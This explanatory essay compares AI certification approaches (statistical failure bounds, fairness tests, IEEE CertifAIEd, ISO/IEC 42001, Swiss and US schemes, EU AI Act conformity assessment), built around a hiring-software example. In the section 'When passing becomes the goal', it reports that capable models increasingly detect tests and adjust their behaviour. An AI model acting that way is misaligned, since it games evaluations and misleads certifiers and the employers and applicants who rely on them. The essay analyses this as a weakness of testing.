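Some requirements are easier to test because people agree on what a failure is. Suppose the hiring software should never reject an application because it misread the file format. A certifier draws 300 applications at random and finds no such failure. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The certifier can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, *n* independent trials without a failure give a 95% upper limit of about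 3/*n* on the failure rate.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose certifying high-risk AI systems against limits of this kind. They object that the EU's AI Act and similar rules require acceptable risk without stating a number. Before any testing, a public authority would set the highest acceptable probability of failure, δ, and the range of inputs for which it must hold, ε. A system would pass if the upper limit on its failure rate was no higher than δ. Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit, since society accepts that some people will die at any speed it allows. They want the authority to make this choice in public instead of leaving it to the developer.

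Their test can estimate how often a model would fail, even if it never fails during testing. In their main example, a car's emergency braking system, the tester adds random glare, scratches or noise to a photo of a pedestrian and records how confident the model is in its most likely wrong answer. If these confidence scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), or can be mathematically transformed to follow one, the tester can estimate how often the model would choose a wrong answer. The tester then averages the estimates for many photos and adds a safety margin.

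The method needs no access to the model's internals, but its formal guarantee depends on the scores following a bell curve. When researchers added random typing errors to text for language models, the scores often did not. In one such experiment, the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true figures, which would be accurate enough for a limit of 5%. For the braking system, however, Levy and Perl use a limit from aviation of one failure in a billion hours, and an error that size is more than a million times larger than one in a billion.

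The safety margin is also a problem at this level. Levy and Perl calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires about 2.3/*t*² photos for a margin of *t* at 99% confidence. A margin of one percentage point takes about 23,000 photos, but a margin of one in a billion takes more than two billion billion. Their proposal is more convincing for less strict limits than for the one in their example. They report no test results for a braking system and leave certifying a real one to future work.

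Any such certificate applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the trials. Suppose three of the 300 applications came from people with foreign qualifications. Three successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% in that group, so an employer that recruits mainly abroad cannot rely on the 1% limit. Levy and Perl accept that a change in conditions invalidates the certified rate. They suggest that a monitor in the car could detect unfamiliar conditions and switch to a safe manoeuvre.

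They also require a new test after every material update. This is sensible, but repeated testing gives a bad product more chances to pass. If a vendor submits 20 slightly different versions, each with a true failure rate of 1%, the chance that at least one gets through 300 trials without a failure is about 63%. The certifier should therefore record failed attempts as well.

Rare harms are the hardest to catch. A failure that affects one application in 10,000 has a 3% chance of appearing in 300 trials, but it would affect about 100 people in a million. The certifier would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to lower the upper limit to one in 10,000. Levy and Perl also exclude fairness, explainability and deliberate attacks from their certificate, so a system could pass their test and still discriminate.

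### Whether the test measures fairness

A program that picked applicants at random would shortlist women and men at about the same rate, so with enough applicants its impact ratio would be close to 1. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) warns that AI tools for screening résumés can look unbiased simply because they are bad at judging applicants. In that case the ratio lacks construct validity, because it is meant to measure fairness but partly measures incompetence. A certifier can guard against this by also testing whether the software recognises good applicants.

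Testing whether hiring software is accurate requires a record of which applicants were good, and that record often comes from earlier managers' decisions. If those managers undervalued older applicants, software that copies them will look accurate. In research described in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Sariola and colleagues adjusted data from a large study of age discrimination in hiring so that the age groups had equal base rates. The resulting models looked fair by the usual measures. Once the researchers corrected the biased labels in the test data, an absolute disparity of 10% remained, and in some conditions the direction of the discrimination reversed.

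Averages can also miss people whose circumstances differ from those of most applicants. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) points out that an assessment can predict performance well on average and still screen out a disabled person for reasons unrelated to the job. For example, software that scores eye contact in video interviews may penalise a blind applicant, and comparing women's and men's results would not reveal this.

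The same review cites a study with more than 30,000 evaluations of matched résumés, which found almost no effect of gender or race overall. This is favourable evidence about the tools under those conditions, but it does not rule out a result like Barcelona's, where the disparities could have come from the vacancies, the search platform or the staff.

With generative models, the tester has even more choices. Vladimirova and colleagues cite research in which changing "a person" to "one person" in a request altered the demographic mix of the people in AI-generated pictures. They also note that many fairness tests discard refusals as missing data. A careers chatbot that refused to answer questions from one religious group could then score well on the answers it did give.

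### When passing becomes the goal

A pass mark gives developers a reason to improve the number in the easiest way. A vendor with Barcelona's results could shortlist more women for part-time jobs until the overall ratio looked good, while changing nothing for full-time jobs. A certifier can make this harder and prevent the vendor from reporting only its most flattering test by choosing the measure, the groups and the data before anyone sees a result.

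Some models can also detect when they are being tested. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that the most capable systems are getting better at this and at adjusting their behaviour in response. Developers have reported signs of this in the system cards of some recent models.

Such awareness does not prove that a model would cheat on a fairness test, but it makes test results weaker evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. If a model behaves better whenever its input looks like a test, running 30,000 trials instead of 300 would still sample only its behaviour under observation. The problem mainly concerns hiring products built on large language models, since a simple scoring formula cannot recognise a test. Certifiers can reduce it by testing with real job applications during normal work and by checking results after the product is sold.

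### Grades that cancel out

A scheme that tests many things often combines the results into one grade. The AI Ethics Impact Group considered two ways to do this. With averages, as in school marks, a good result makes up for a bad one. With minimum requirements, as in water quality ratings, one bad result lowers the grade whatever the others are. The group recommended minimum requirements because it considered every indicator necessary. It acknowledged that developers would then have little reason to improve on the minimum, and suggested adding a plus sign to the grades of those who did.

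Hauschke and Hildebrandt's specification uses averages instead. It converts the grades A to G into scores from 0 to 6 and takes the rounded average. It also combines three criteria under the name "fairness", one of which was part of a separate value, environmental sustainability, in the original model. A product could be graded like this:

| Criterion under "fairness" | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
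| Assuring fairness during development | G | 6 |
| Working and supply chain conditions | A | 0 |
| Ecologically sustainable development | A | 0 |
| Overall | C | 6/3 = 2 |

The developer in this example has done nothing to check whether the product discriminates, but gets a C for fairness because of its suppliers' working conditions and its use of renewable energy. If the lowest grade decided the result, the product would get a G. An employer can avoid being misled by asking for the separate grades, if the scheme publishes them.

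### Whether a flawed test is better than none

Defenders of certification can accept all these objections and still reply, often correctly, that a flawed test keeps some bad products off the market. If a vendor's software shortlists women at a third of the rate of men, across thousands of similar applicants, the vendor needs to explain the gap, even though a ratio of 0.9 would not prove the software fair.

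Suppose 20 of 100 hiring products are seriously biased, and a test catches half of them but wrongly fails a tenth of the others. Then 10 biased products and 72 acceptable ones pass and are certified. An employer who chooses at random among the certified products has about a 12% chance of getting a biased one, down from 20% without the test.

The benefit can disappear if employers rely on the certificate too much. Suppose their own checks would have caught 12 of the 20 biased products, leaving eight. If they stop checking because products are certified, the 10 biased products that passed the test remain, so the test has made things worse. If they keep checking and catch the same share of those 10, only four remain.

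The benefit also depends on biased products continuing to fail. If their vendors learn to pass without fixing the bias, and the test catches only two of the 20, then 18 biased products and 72 acceptable ones get certificates. Biased products then make up 20% of those certified, the same share as without the test.

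## What voluntary ethics certificates examine

Several organisations certify AI against ethical criteria, although no law requires it. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) notes that certifiers of ordinary software look mainly at functionality and security, while certifiers of AI must also consider accuracy, fairness and transparency. CertifAIEd, a scheme that belongs to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also writes technical standards, has published the most detail about how it does this. It certifies a particular product, service or system, so the hiring vendor could apply to have version 4 of its software certified.

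CertifAIEd has four sets of criteria, which IEEE SA's *City of Vienna Earns IEEE AI Ethics Certification Mark* (2021) defines in a sentence each (IEEE SA is the association's standards arm). The questions about hiring software are invented:

| Criteria set | Subject | A question it might raise about hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | The values built into a design, and openness about the choices behind it | Do applicants know that software ranks them? |
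| Accountability | The responsibility of people and organisations for what a system does | Who at the vendor answers for a wrong rejection? |
| Algorithmic bias | Systematic errors that lead to unfair outcomes | Does the software rank women below equally suitable men? |
| Privacy | Respect for the private life and public identity of a person or group | Who else can see the applications? |

The assessment can cover any selection of the four, depending on what matters most for the product, so a product does not need to pass all of them.

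For each set, a group of volunteer experts identified the factors that promote the quality in question, which IEEE calls drivers, and the factors that undermine it, which IEEE calls inhibitors. The lists below come from IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Accountability* and *Ontological Specification for Ethical Transparency*.

| | Accountability | Transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Capable governance; clear and consistent operation; human oversight; informed users who can opt out or object; upkeep of the product's "ethical profile" | Capable governance; clear and consistent operation; users' awareness that they are dealing with AI; confidence in the system's behaviour; accessible control and feedback; upkeep of transparency over time |
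| Inhibitors | Random and systematic errors; rubber stamping; missing or inadequate records | Hiding side effects or deceiving people; fear of liability; protection of trade secrets |

The applicant must show how it deals with the inhibitors as well as the drivers. It must produce test records, records of past incidents and an emergency procedure such as a "red button". It does not have to show that its system makes no random errors, because the accountability specification assumes that every AI system makes some.

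Each requirement is mandatory or recommended and applies to particular parties, such as the developer or the company that operates the system. Products with a low impact on people have to meet only some of the requirements, while those that could injure people or harm their welfare have to meet them all.

Both specifications state that they are not IEEE standards. They contain only the top level of the criteria. The accountability set has one level of more detailed criteria below that, and the transparency set has two.

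### From enquiry to mark

IEEE's *AI Ethics Certification* divides the process into four phases:

1. **Enquiry.** An assessor authorised by IEEE meets the company to discuss its goals, budget and timetable. They agree on which product to assess and on the scope.
2. **Ethical profiling.** The assessor and the company agree on which human values the product affects and how strongly. The resulting risk profile determines which criteria sets apply.
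3. **Assessment.** The assessor gives the company the relevant criteria, explains them and comments on the evidence it collects. The company then submits a "Case for Ethics", a document arguing that the product meets each criterion.
4. **Certification and mark.** A separate certifier, also authorised by IEEE, reviews the Case for Ethics and related material and writes a report. If the certifier is satisfied, the company receives a certificate and the right to use the mark, and the product goes into a registry.

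The company therefore helps choose the criteria it is assessed against. If the vendor of the hiring software and its assessor agreed that accountability mattered most, the software might earn the mark without any assessment against the bias criteria. At the end, the certifier reviews documents. IEEE's description of this phase does not mention the certifier running the software or testing it on job applications.

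### One requirement, from wording to evidence

The accountability specification includes a requirement on rubber stamping, which is meant to catch companies that only pretend to care about ethics. IEEE describes rubber stamping as doing just enough to look compliant, by following the letter of an ethical requirement instead of its spirit. To avoid it, a company must have an ethics policy that is "implementable, measurable, and publicly communicable", and its board must consider ethics regularly.

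The specification lists seven kinds of evidence:

- organisational charts
- annual reports
- questionnaires completed by business partners and interested third parties
- minutes of board meetings on ethics
- a named person responsible for carrying out the policy
- a register of ethical issues
- attention to values and ethics when recruiting staff and partners, training them and starting new projects.

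The assessor scores the evidence from 1 to 5. The usual pass mark is 3, which means "meets baseline requirements", but a riskier product may need a higher score. To pass, a product must also have no critical findings on the mandatory requirements.

Suppose the hiring vendor submits minutes of four board meetings, each with ethics on the agenda, and a register of 12 issues. This is better evidence than a policy on a website, because someone had to hold the meetings and record the issues. An assessor who reads the register may also find that the company has left a complaint about older applicants open for a year. But a company could produce all seven items without changing a product. The specification does not require an example of a release the board delayed, or define how many meetings count as regular. The questionnaires are the only item that outsiders fill in, and business partners may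 not want to criticise a company they depend on.

Other requirements call for evidence about the system itself. For transparency, the evidence that supports confidence in the system's behaviour includes its accuracy, logs of its inputs and results, and audit reports on its behaviour over time. The accountability specification varies the amount of human review by product. A thermostat needs review only during design and manufacture, but software that makes human resources decisions needs it throughout its life.

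The evidence does not always match the requirement. One requirement in the transparency specification is to avoid bias and discrimination in the system's architecture. It and three other requirements share a list of nine kinds of evidence, including consent documents, a way to opt out, a way to challenge decisions and information about the company's major shareholders. The list does not include a comparison of results for different groups of people. The more detailed levels or the separate bias criteria may require one, but a vendor certified for transparency alone would not necessarily have to be assessed against the bias criteria.

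### An email sorter in Vienna

The first real test of CertifAIEd took place at Wiener Stadtwerke, a company owned by the City of Vienna that provides energy, public transport, cemeteries and other services. Dietmar Schabus, a data scientist at the company, describes the test in IEEE SA's *The IEEE CertifAIEd Framework for AI Ethics*.

Wiener Stadtwerke's energy business received more than 1,000 customer emails a day. Somebody had to skim each one and assign it to one of about 15 categories so that it reached the right team. This took just under 30 seconds an email, which added up to one person's whole working day. The company built software to do the sorting and trained it on several hundred thousand emails that staff had already categorised. Employees still read every email and decide how to answer it.

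A panel of five IEEE experts considered how likely the software was to undermine each of 26 values, including dignity, trust and the avoidance of discrimination. They rated it low risk, which seems reasonable because a customer whose email goes to the wrong team will probably just wait longer for a reply. The panel chose accountability as the most relevant criteria set and, because of the low risk, applied only part of it.

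That part still contained 43 criteria. A slide presentation by Neppel, Schabus and colleagues (2022), in *KI in der öffentlichen Verwaltung*, lists six of them. Three are fairly technical: error analysis, tuning the model's settings, and reducing false positives. The others concern the organisation: human authority and autonomy, "adopting a layered approach", and avoiding inaction, delay and indifference.

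For each criterion, Wiener Stadtwerke submitted evidence such as screenshots, minutes of meetings, job descriptions, strategy papers and results of data analysis. The Case for Ethics came to 150 pages. The experts commented on how well the company met each criterion, suggested improvements and concluded that the software deserved certification.

Schabus considers the framework excellent and the scrutiny sufficient to protect the people affected and society at large. Schabus's account is useful evidence that a company can complete the process, but it comes from the company that earned the certificate. It does not include the software's error rate, the experts' scores or the Case for Ethics. A reader who was thinking of using the framework commented under the article to ask for the full report, or at least the lists of values and criteria, but the page shows no reply.

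The public statements were broader than the assessment. IEEE announced in a press release that the City of Vienna had become the first city in the world to earn the mark, although the experts had assessed one email sorter at one city-owned company. In the same release, the company's deputy director general stressed data security and data protection when explaining why it had sought certification. Wiener Stadtwerke writes on its website that the certification programme is meant to ensure "transparency, privacy and more". That describes the programme fairly, but the experts had chosen neither the transparency nor the privacy set for this software. A customer could easily conclude that the experts had approved the way the company handles personal data.

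### Certifying the organisation instead

ISO/IEC 42001 instead covers an organisation's procedures for managing AI. *AI Certification* (2021), a survey of early schemes, identified the certification of companies' AI development processes as a gap in the market, and suggested that ISO's work on a management standard might fill it. ISO and the IEC published the standard in December 2023.

To earn a certificate, an organisation needs an AI policy, clear responsibilities and a procedure for assessing and reducing the risks of its AI systems. It must also assess how those systems could affect individuals and society, audit itself, and have senior managers review the results. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls covering subjects such as data quality and information for users. The organisation can leave out controls it does not need but must justify each omission in writing.

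The standard does not set a minimum ratio between the shortlisting rates of women and men. If the hiring vendor sets a minimum of 0.9 and decides to test it every quarter, an auditor can ask for the test records and, if the ratio fell to 0.7 in the spring, ask what the vendor did about it. In one respect this goes further than a single product test, because it examines how the company responds to a bad result. But another vendor could choose a minimum of 0.7, or a different measure of fairness, and also earn a certificate if it followed its own procedures and could justify the choice.

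ISO/IEC 42006 applies to the certifiers. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, with rules on matters such as what auditors must know about AI and how much time they need for an audit. It adds no requirements for AI products. Certifiers were already issuing ISO/IEC 42001 certificates before ISO published these rules in 2025, so a company may hold a certificate from an audit that did not follow them.

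Under the general standard, a certificate lasts three years. In the first stage of the initial audit, auditors check whether the organisation is ready. In the second, they examine whether its management system meets the standard and works in practice. They return at least once a year and carry out a fuller audit before the certificate expires. They generally rely on samples of records and interviews, so they may not look at every AI product within the certificate's scope.

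Accreditation for this work is still spreading. In *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation*, Lagonsin (2026) reported in September that an Australian certifier had become one of only four approved by the accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand to certify against ISO/IEC 42001.

### What a certificate holder may say

ISO/IEC 17021-1 also restricts how companies can advertise a management-system certificate. They may not put the certifier's mark on a product or its packaging, or use it in any other way that people could take to mean that the product itself conforms. They may state on packaging or in accompanying information that they have a certified management system, provided that they name the company, the standard and the certifier. For the hiring vendor, this works out as follows:

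| Statement | Acceptable with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate? |
|---|---|
| "Our AI management system is certified to ISO/IEC 42001 by [name of certifier]." | Yes, if the statement stays within the scope of the certificate |
| "The maker of this software, [name of vendor], has an AI management system certified to ISO/IEC 42001 by [name of certifier]." | Yes |
| "Our ranking software is ISO/IEC 42001 certified." | No, because the certificate does not cover products |
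| "Independent auditors have certified that our software is fair." | No, because the auditors assessed procedures |
| The certifier's mark on the software's log-in screen | No, because users could take it as approval of the software |

An announcement can follow these rules and still give too favourable an impression. Loyalty Juggernaut (2026), which makes software for customer loyalty programmes, announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification under a headline that included the words "Advances Responsible AI". The company did not claim in the headline that any product was certified, but a customer who does not know the standard could read it that way.

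A CertifAIEd certificate does cover a product, so the holder can say more. According to IEEE, it indicates that the product "has met the relevant ethical criteria". An accurate statement would therefore name the product, the version and the criteria sets, for example "version 4 of our software meets the CertifAIEd criteria for accountability". The certificate would not show that the software is unbiased or ethical in general. IEEE is less careful in its advertising, where IEEE SA's *IEEE CertifAIEd™* calls the scheme "The Global Mark of Ethical and Trustworthy AI".

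Buyers could also confuse the mark with a lesser one. IEEE SA's *What is the IEEE CertifAIEd Assessment Licensing & Product Registry Program* describes a logo with the words "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd". An individual assessor who has passed two courses carries out what IEEE calls a basic review, and the company pays $499 a year to be listed in a registry of assessed products. IEEE states that this review does not meet the requirements for certification. A company can later upgrade to full certification for a one-time fee of $2,999, less the listing fee. An employer who sees "assessed" on one product and "certified" on a rival may not realise that only the second has been through a certifier's review.

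### The Swiss Digital Trust Label

The Digital Trust Label applies to digital services, whether or not they use AI. The Swiss Digital Initiative, a foundation in Geneva, launched it in January 2022. The initiative's *Digital Trust Criteria* (2023) sets out 35 criteria for security, data protection, reliability and fair interaction with users. A group of experts led by EPFL, a Swiss university of technology, spent two years developing them.

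SGS, a large Swiss testing and certification company, audits the service. According to SGS's *Digital Trust Label certification*, a panel of experts then reviews the findings, and the service must meet all the criteria to receive the label. The label lasts three years. The industry association digitalswitzerland mentions two quality checks during that time and gives the price as 22,000 to 45,000 Swiss francs. Speaking to the Indian news site ThePrint, a representative of the initiative described the payment as "a small fee to the auditors", which may be true for a bank but is unlikely to be true for a start-up.

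Anyone can read the full list of criteria for the Swiss Digital Initiative's *Digital Trust Label*, whereas IEEE's specifications contain only the top level of its criteria. The Swiss scheme also publicly lists the services that have earned the label, and each certificate has a QR code that makes it hard to forge.

According to m-q.ch's *Start of the next chapter for the Digital Trust Label*, the initiative has since updated the standard for AI and then transferred the label to SGS, which announced the handover in January 2025. SGS now both owns the label and audits services for it, though the expert panel still makes the decision.

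### Points for good answers

The Responsible AI Institute, an American non-profit, published a draft of its certification scheme, *Responsible AI Certification* (2022), with sample questions for AI in human resources. Auditors ask 89 questions about an AI system and require documents to support the answers. The questions cover six areas: system operations, explainability, accountability, consumer protection, bias and fairness, and robustness.

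Each answer earns up to three or five points. A system needs at least half the available points in every area, and its total then determines its level:

| Share of all points | Level |
|---|---|
| 50–59.9% | Certified |
| 60–69.9% | Silver |
| 70–79.9% | Gold |
| 80% or more | Platinum |

Because each area has a minimum score, a system cannot pass with almost no points for bias and fairness, but it can still earn a high level with a mediocre score in that area. If all six areas had the same number of points, a system with 50% for bias and fairness and 86% in each of the other areas would reach 80% overall and earn Platinum.

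Some points also reward arrangements that may not help. One question covers who provides the AI system and who can modify it. An employer gets five points for hiring software it built and can change, three for purchased software that can be modified, and none for purchased software that cannot. The institute argues that an internal team can correct errors faster, which is plausible, but a small employer's homemade software could easily be more biased than a well-tested product.

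Another question is how much human support the system has. Full human support for every aspect earns five points. A system earns one point whether it has some human support for most aspects or no human support for most aspects. If none of the listed answers fits, the employer can write its own, and the auditor decides how many points to award.

The draft has the advantage of adapting its examples to a particular industry. *AI Certification* reports that the requirements of certification programmes for specific niches tend to fit their goals more closely. A question about whether employers explain rejections to applicants is easier to answer and check than one about transparency in general. CertifAIEd also allows its criteria to be tailored to a sector or culture.

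### How the schemes compare

| | IEEE CertifAIEd | ISO/IEC 42001 | Digital Trust Label | Responsible AI Institute (2022 draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | A product, service or system | An organisation's AI management system | A digital service | An AI system in a particular industry |
| Evidence | A written case with supporting documents | Documents, records and interviews | An audit against 35 criteria | Answers to 89 questions, with documents |
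| Assessor | An authorised assessor, then a separate certifier | A certification body, ideally accredited | SGS, then an expert panel | Auditors |
| Renewal | Limited validity; the specifications do not give the length | Three years, with audits at least yearly | Three years, with two checks | Left to a later guidebook |
| Public output | A mark and a registry entry | A certificate with a stated scope | A label, a list of services and the full criteria | A mark with a level; the detailed report goes to the applicant |
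| Known certificates | At least two | No complete public count | Five companies by May 2022 | None reported in the draft |
| Known refusals | No published figure | No published total | Some, number not given | None reported in the draft |

None of these schemes publishes the full evidence behind a certificate, so an employer who wants to know the vendor's shortlisting rates still has to ask the vendor.

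The two CertifAIEd certificates are the one in Vienna and one for Digicust, a company that makes AI software for customs paperwork. TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, issued the second in 2024 after a process that took about a year and covered technical features as well as ethics. There may be others, since IEEE SA's *IEEE CertifAIEd™ Product Certification* links to a registry of certified products but does not state how many certificates IEEE has issued, refused or withdrawn. By contrast, IEEE SA's *The Need for IEEE CertifAIEd™* lists about 300 authorised assessors by name.

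The Swiss label started faster. Zahn (2022), in *Swiss Digital Initiative takes the Digital Trust Label to the international level*, reported that five Swiss companies had earned it within about four months and that 14 more had committed to getting it that year. The initiative told ThePrint that some companies had failed the audit. Of the four schemes, only this one has a public statement that it has turned applicants away, but without the number of failures or the reasons for them, a buyer can't tell how hard the label is to earn.

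Refusals are also hard to count for ISO/IEC 42001, because failing an audit usually delays a certificate rather than leading to a formal refusal. If auditors find a serious fault, the organisation must correct it before getting a certificate. The certifier must repeat the second stage of the audit if it cannot confirm the correction within six months. An organisation that gives up at this point never appears among the certificate holders. A low number of formal refusals could therefore mean that certifiers are lenient, that weak applicants drop out, or that organisations fix their faults in time. To tell these apart, certifiers would have to publish how many organisations applied, how many withdrew, and how many serious faults auditors found.

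## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The CertifAIEd mark and ISO/IEC 42001 certificate are voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act sets mandatory requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including software that ranks job applicants. From 2 December 2027, before selling new software of this kind in the EU, a company must assess it against the act's requirements, declare that it meets them and give it a CE mark, like the one on toys and electrical appliances. The act calls this company the provider, and calls a customer that uses the system, such as an employer, the deployer.

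### From classification to the CE mark

The provider first determines whether its system is high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current act, shows two kinds of high-risk system. The first is AI in products that need an outside safety assessment under other EU laws, such as many medical devices. The second is AI for the uses listed in Annex III under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Filtering job applications, for example, comes under employment.

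A provider can argue that a system in one of these areas is not high-risk because it performs only a minor task, such as converting CVs to a common format, but the provider must put its reasons in writing. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people, for instance by predicting their performance at work, so it could not apply to the ranking software. Other cases will be harder to classify, and the European Commission's guidelines on classification were still in draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026).

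A high-risk system has to meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. The examples here are invented:

| Article | Subject | What the hiring vendor might do |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Work out how the software could harm applicants, and reduce those risks |
| 10 | Data | Check whether past hiring decisions in the training data are biased |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Compile a file showing how the software meets the other requirements |
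| 12 | Record-keeping | Make the software log its rankings automatically |
| 13 | Information for deployers | Tell employers how accurate the software is, and for whom |
| 14 | Human oversight | Let recruiters understand and overrule a ranking |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Test the software on unusual or manipulated applications |

None of these articles sets a numerical threshold. They require accuracy to be "appropriate" and training data to be "sufficiently representative". A vendor whose software shortlists women at three-quarters of the rate of men cannot tell from the act whether that gap is acceptable, though laws against discrimination in hiring also apply.

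Annex IV requires the technical file to describe the system's purpose and version, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the tests, the risks, the human oversight and the plan for monitoring the system after sale. The annex uses the word "datasheets" for the part about training data, which covers where the data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it. The file must also contain dated and signed test reports, which model cards rarely include. The file is not public. The provider keeps it for ten years and shows it to the authorities on request, while employers receive only the instructions for use.

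Language models can help a small company find gaps in such documents. *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) describes a tool that compares a model card with five laws and proposed laws, including the AI Act, in under two minutes and for about $3. Twelve practitioners took 28 minutes on average to fill in the card. The tool's ratings of how far a system violated each rule had a rank correlation of 0.63 with those of human experts, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The tool checks only the card's description of the system, so it cannot detect a false entry.

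After the assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, for which it takes sole responsibility. It then adds the CE mark, in digital form if the product is only software. If a notified body (an officially designated outside assessor) took part, its identification number follows the mark. Hiring software will normally have no such number, because the provider does the assessment itself.

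The provider must also register most Annex III systems in an EU database. Each entry includes the system's purpose and a copy of the declaration of conformity, but not the technical file. The public can search the database, except for entries on systems used in law enforcement and migration.

Once the system is on sale, the provider has to collect data on its performance and report serious incidents, including breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, usually within 15 days. The engineering association VDE explains that a substantial modification requires a new assessment, unless the provider planned and documented the change in advance. A provider that described its quarterly retraining in the original file, with limits on what could change, would therefore not need a new assessment every three months.

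### Self-assessment or a notified body

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* reproduces the procedure for self-assessment, which the act calls internal control. The provider checks that its quality management system, meaning its procedures for design, testing and so on, meets the act's requirements. It then examines the technical file to decide whether the AI system complies. Finally, it checks that its development process and its monitoring after sale match what the file describes. Nobody outside the company has to read the file before the product goes on sale. In ISO's terms, the result is a self-declaration, even though the law requires it.

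The other procedure involves a notified body. *Notification*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that a national authority must verify such a body and report it to the Commission and the other member states. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines both the quality management system and the technical file. It can demand more evidence, and it must run its own tests if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate and then carries out periodic audits. A certificate for an Annex III system is valid for up to four years.

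European Commission's *Article 43* sets out which procedure applies:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III systems other than biometrics, such as those for hiring, education, migration or courts | The provider |
| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards | The provider, or a notified body if the provider prefers |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
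| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its own law, often a notified body |

If a biometric system needs an outside assessment and is meant for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions, a public market surveillance authority assesses it instead of a notified body.

The choice of procedure depends only loosely on how much harm a mistake could do. Software that helps officials examine asylum applications needs no outside assessment, although an error could contribute to sending someone back to danger. A museum exhibit that reads visitors' facial expressions may need an outside assessment because it is biometric.

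### What following a standard shows

Harmonised standards are meant to turn the act's general requirements into specifications a provider can follow. The European Commission requests them from two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, it reviews each finished standard and, if the standard accurately reflects the law, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A system that conforms to the standard then benefits from a "presumption of conformity" with the act.

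Suppose a standard described how to check training data for bias, and the hiring vendor followed it. Because of the presumption, an authority that still thought the data inadequate would have to explain why. If the vendor had used its own method instead, it would have to show that the method met the requirement. Using its own method would still be legal, because standards are voluntary.

The presumption of conformity also extends only to the requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof", as the European Commission states in its 2025 request for standards. Complying with a cybersecurity standard, for example, would not create a presumption that a system meets the requirements on human oversight.

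Compliance also does not prove that a system respects people's rights. Under the act, a market surveillance authority can order a provider to deal with the risk when a high-risk system meets all the requirements but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the hiring software followed every standard but consistently rejected suitable disabled applicants, the vendor could not settle the dispute by pointing to the CE mark.

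The act has only one harmonised standard so far, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as covering the quality management systems of AI providers. The Commission's reference to it took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 concerns an organisation's procedures, so following it creates no presumption that a particular product is accurate or that its training data is representative.

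The other standards are late. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) explains that the Commission first requested standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The remaining standards were still in development in October 2026.

### Whether committees settle ethical questions

If a future standard required women's shortlisting rate to be at least four-fifths of men's, a technical committee would in effect have chosen a definition of fairness for the whole EU market. Without a number in the standard, each provider would make that choice itself. Critics object that people with no democratic mandate are deciding how much protection a right deserves.

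Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, asked the Commission for the affiliations of the experts on JTC 21, the committee that drafts the AI standards. The Commission answered that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. In July 2025 the group complained to the European Ombudsman, arguing that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting and that the public has a right to know whom the experts work for.

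In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission pointed to several controls. It decides which standards to request, receives a progress report every six months, and reviews each standard before publishing a reference to it. Seven of its officials were following JTC 21's work as non-voting observers. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The European Parliament or a member state can also object to a standard later, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

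Organisations that represent the public also take part. In an earlier answer to Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Commission (2025) named groups representing consumers, workers and children, as well as the network of Europe's equality bodies. It said many more such groups were involved than for other product safety laws, but accepted that fundamental rights might be a new challenge for this kind of law.

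These controls are a good answer to the criticism that private bodies can write whatever they like, but a weaker answer to the ethical objection. The Commission also told the Ombudsman that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard meets the legal objectives. Ratios of 0.8 and 0.9 might both meet those objectives, and the committee would then choose between them.

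In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (25 November 2026), the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards and is working to involve civil society more, but suggested ways for it to encourage the standards bodies to be more open. The decision is about the Commission's conduct, so it does not settle whether the committee's membership is balanced.

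The rush to finish the standards may make objections less effective. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that AI standards could skip the final formal vote if the earlier consultation, the enquiry, was positive. The committee would then address any comments in the next version. Everyone can still comment, and the two organisations call the measure exceptional and temporary. However, if an equality body spotted a serious flaw during the enquiry, the standard might still be published with that flaw.

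### An emotion detector that passed

Without a full set of standards, some developers use assessment catalogues from research institutes. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) applies a catalogue from Germany's Fraunhofer institutes to RIOT, an art installation that shows an interactive film. A webcam records the viewer's face, software classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the plot changes accordingly.

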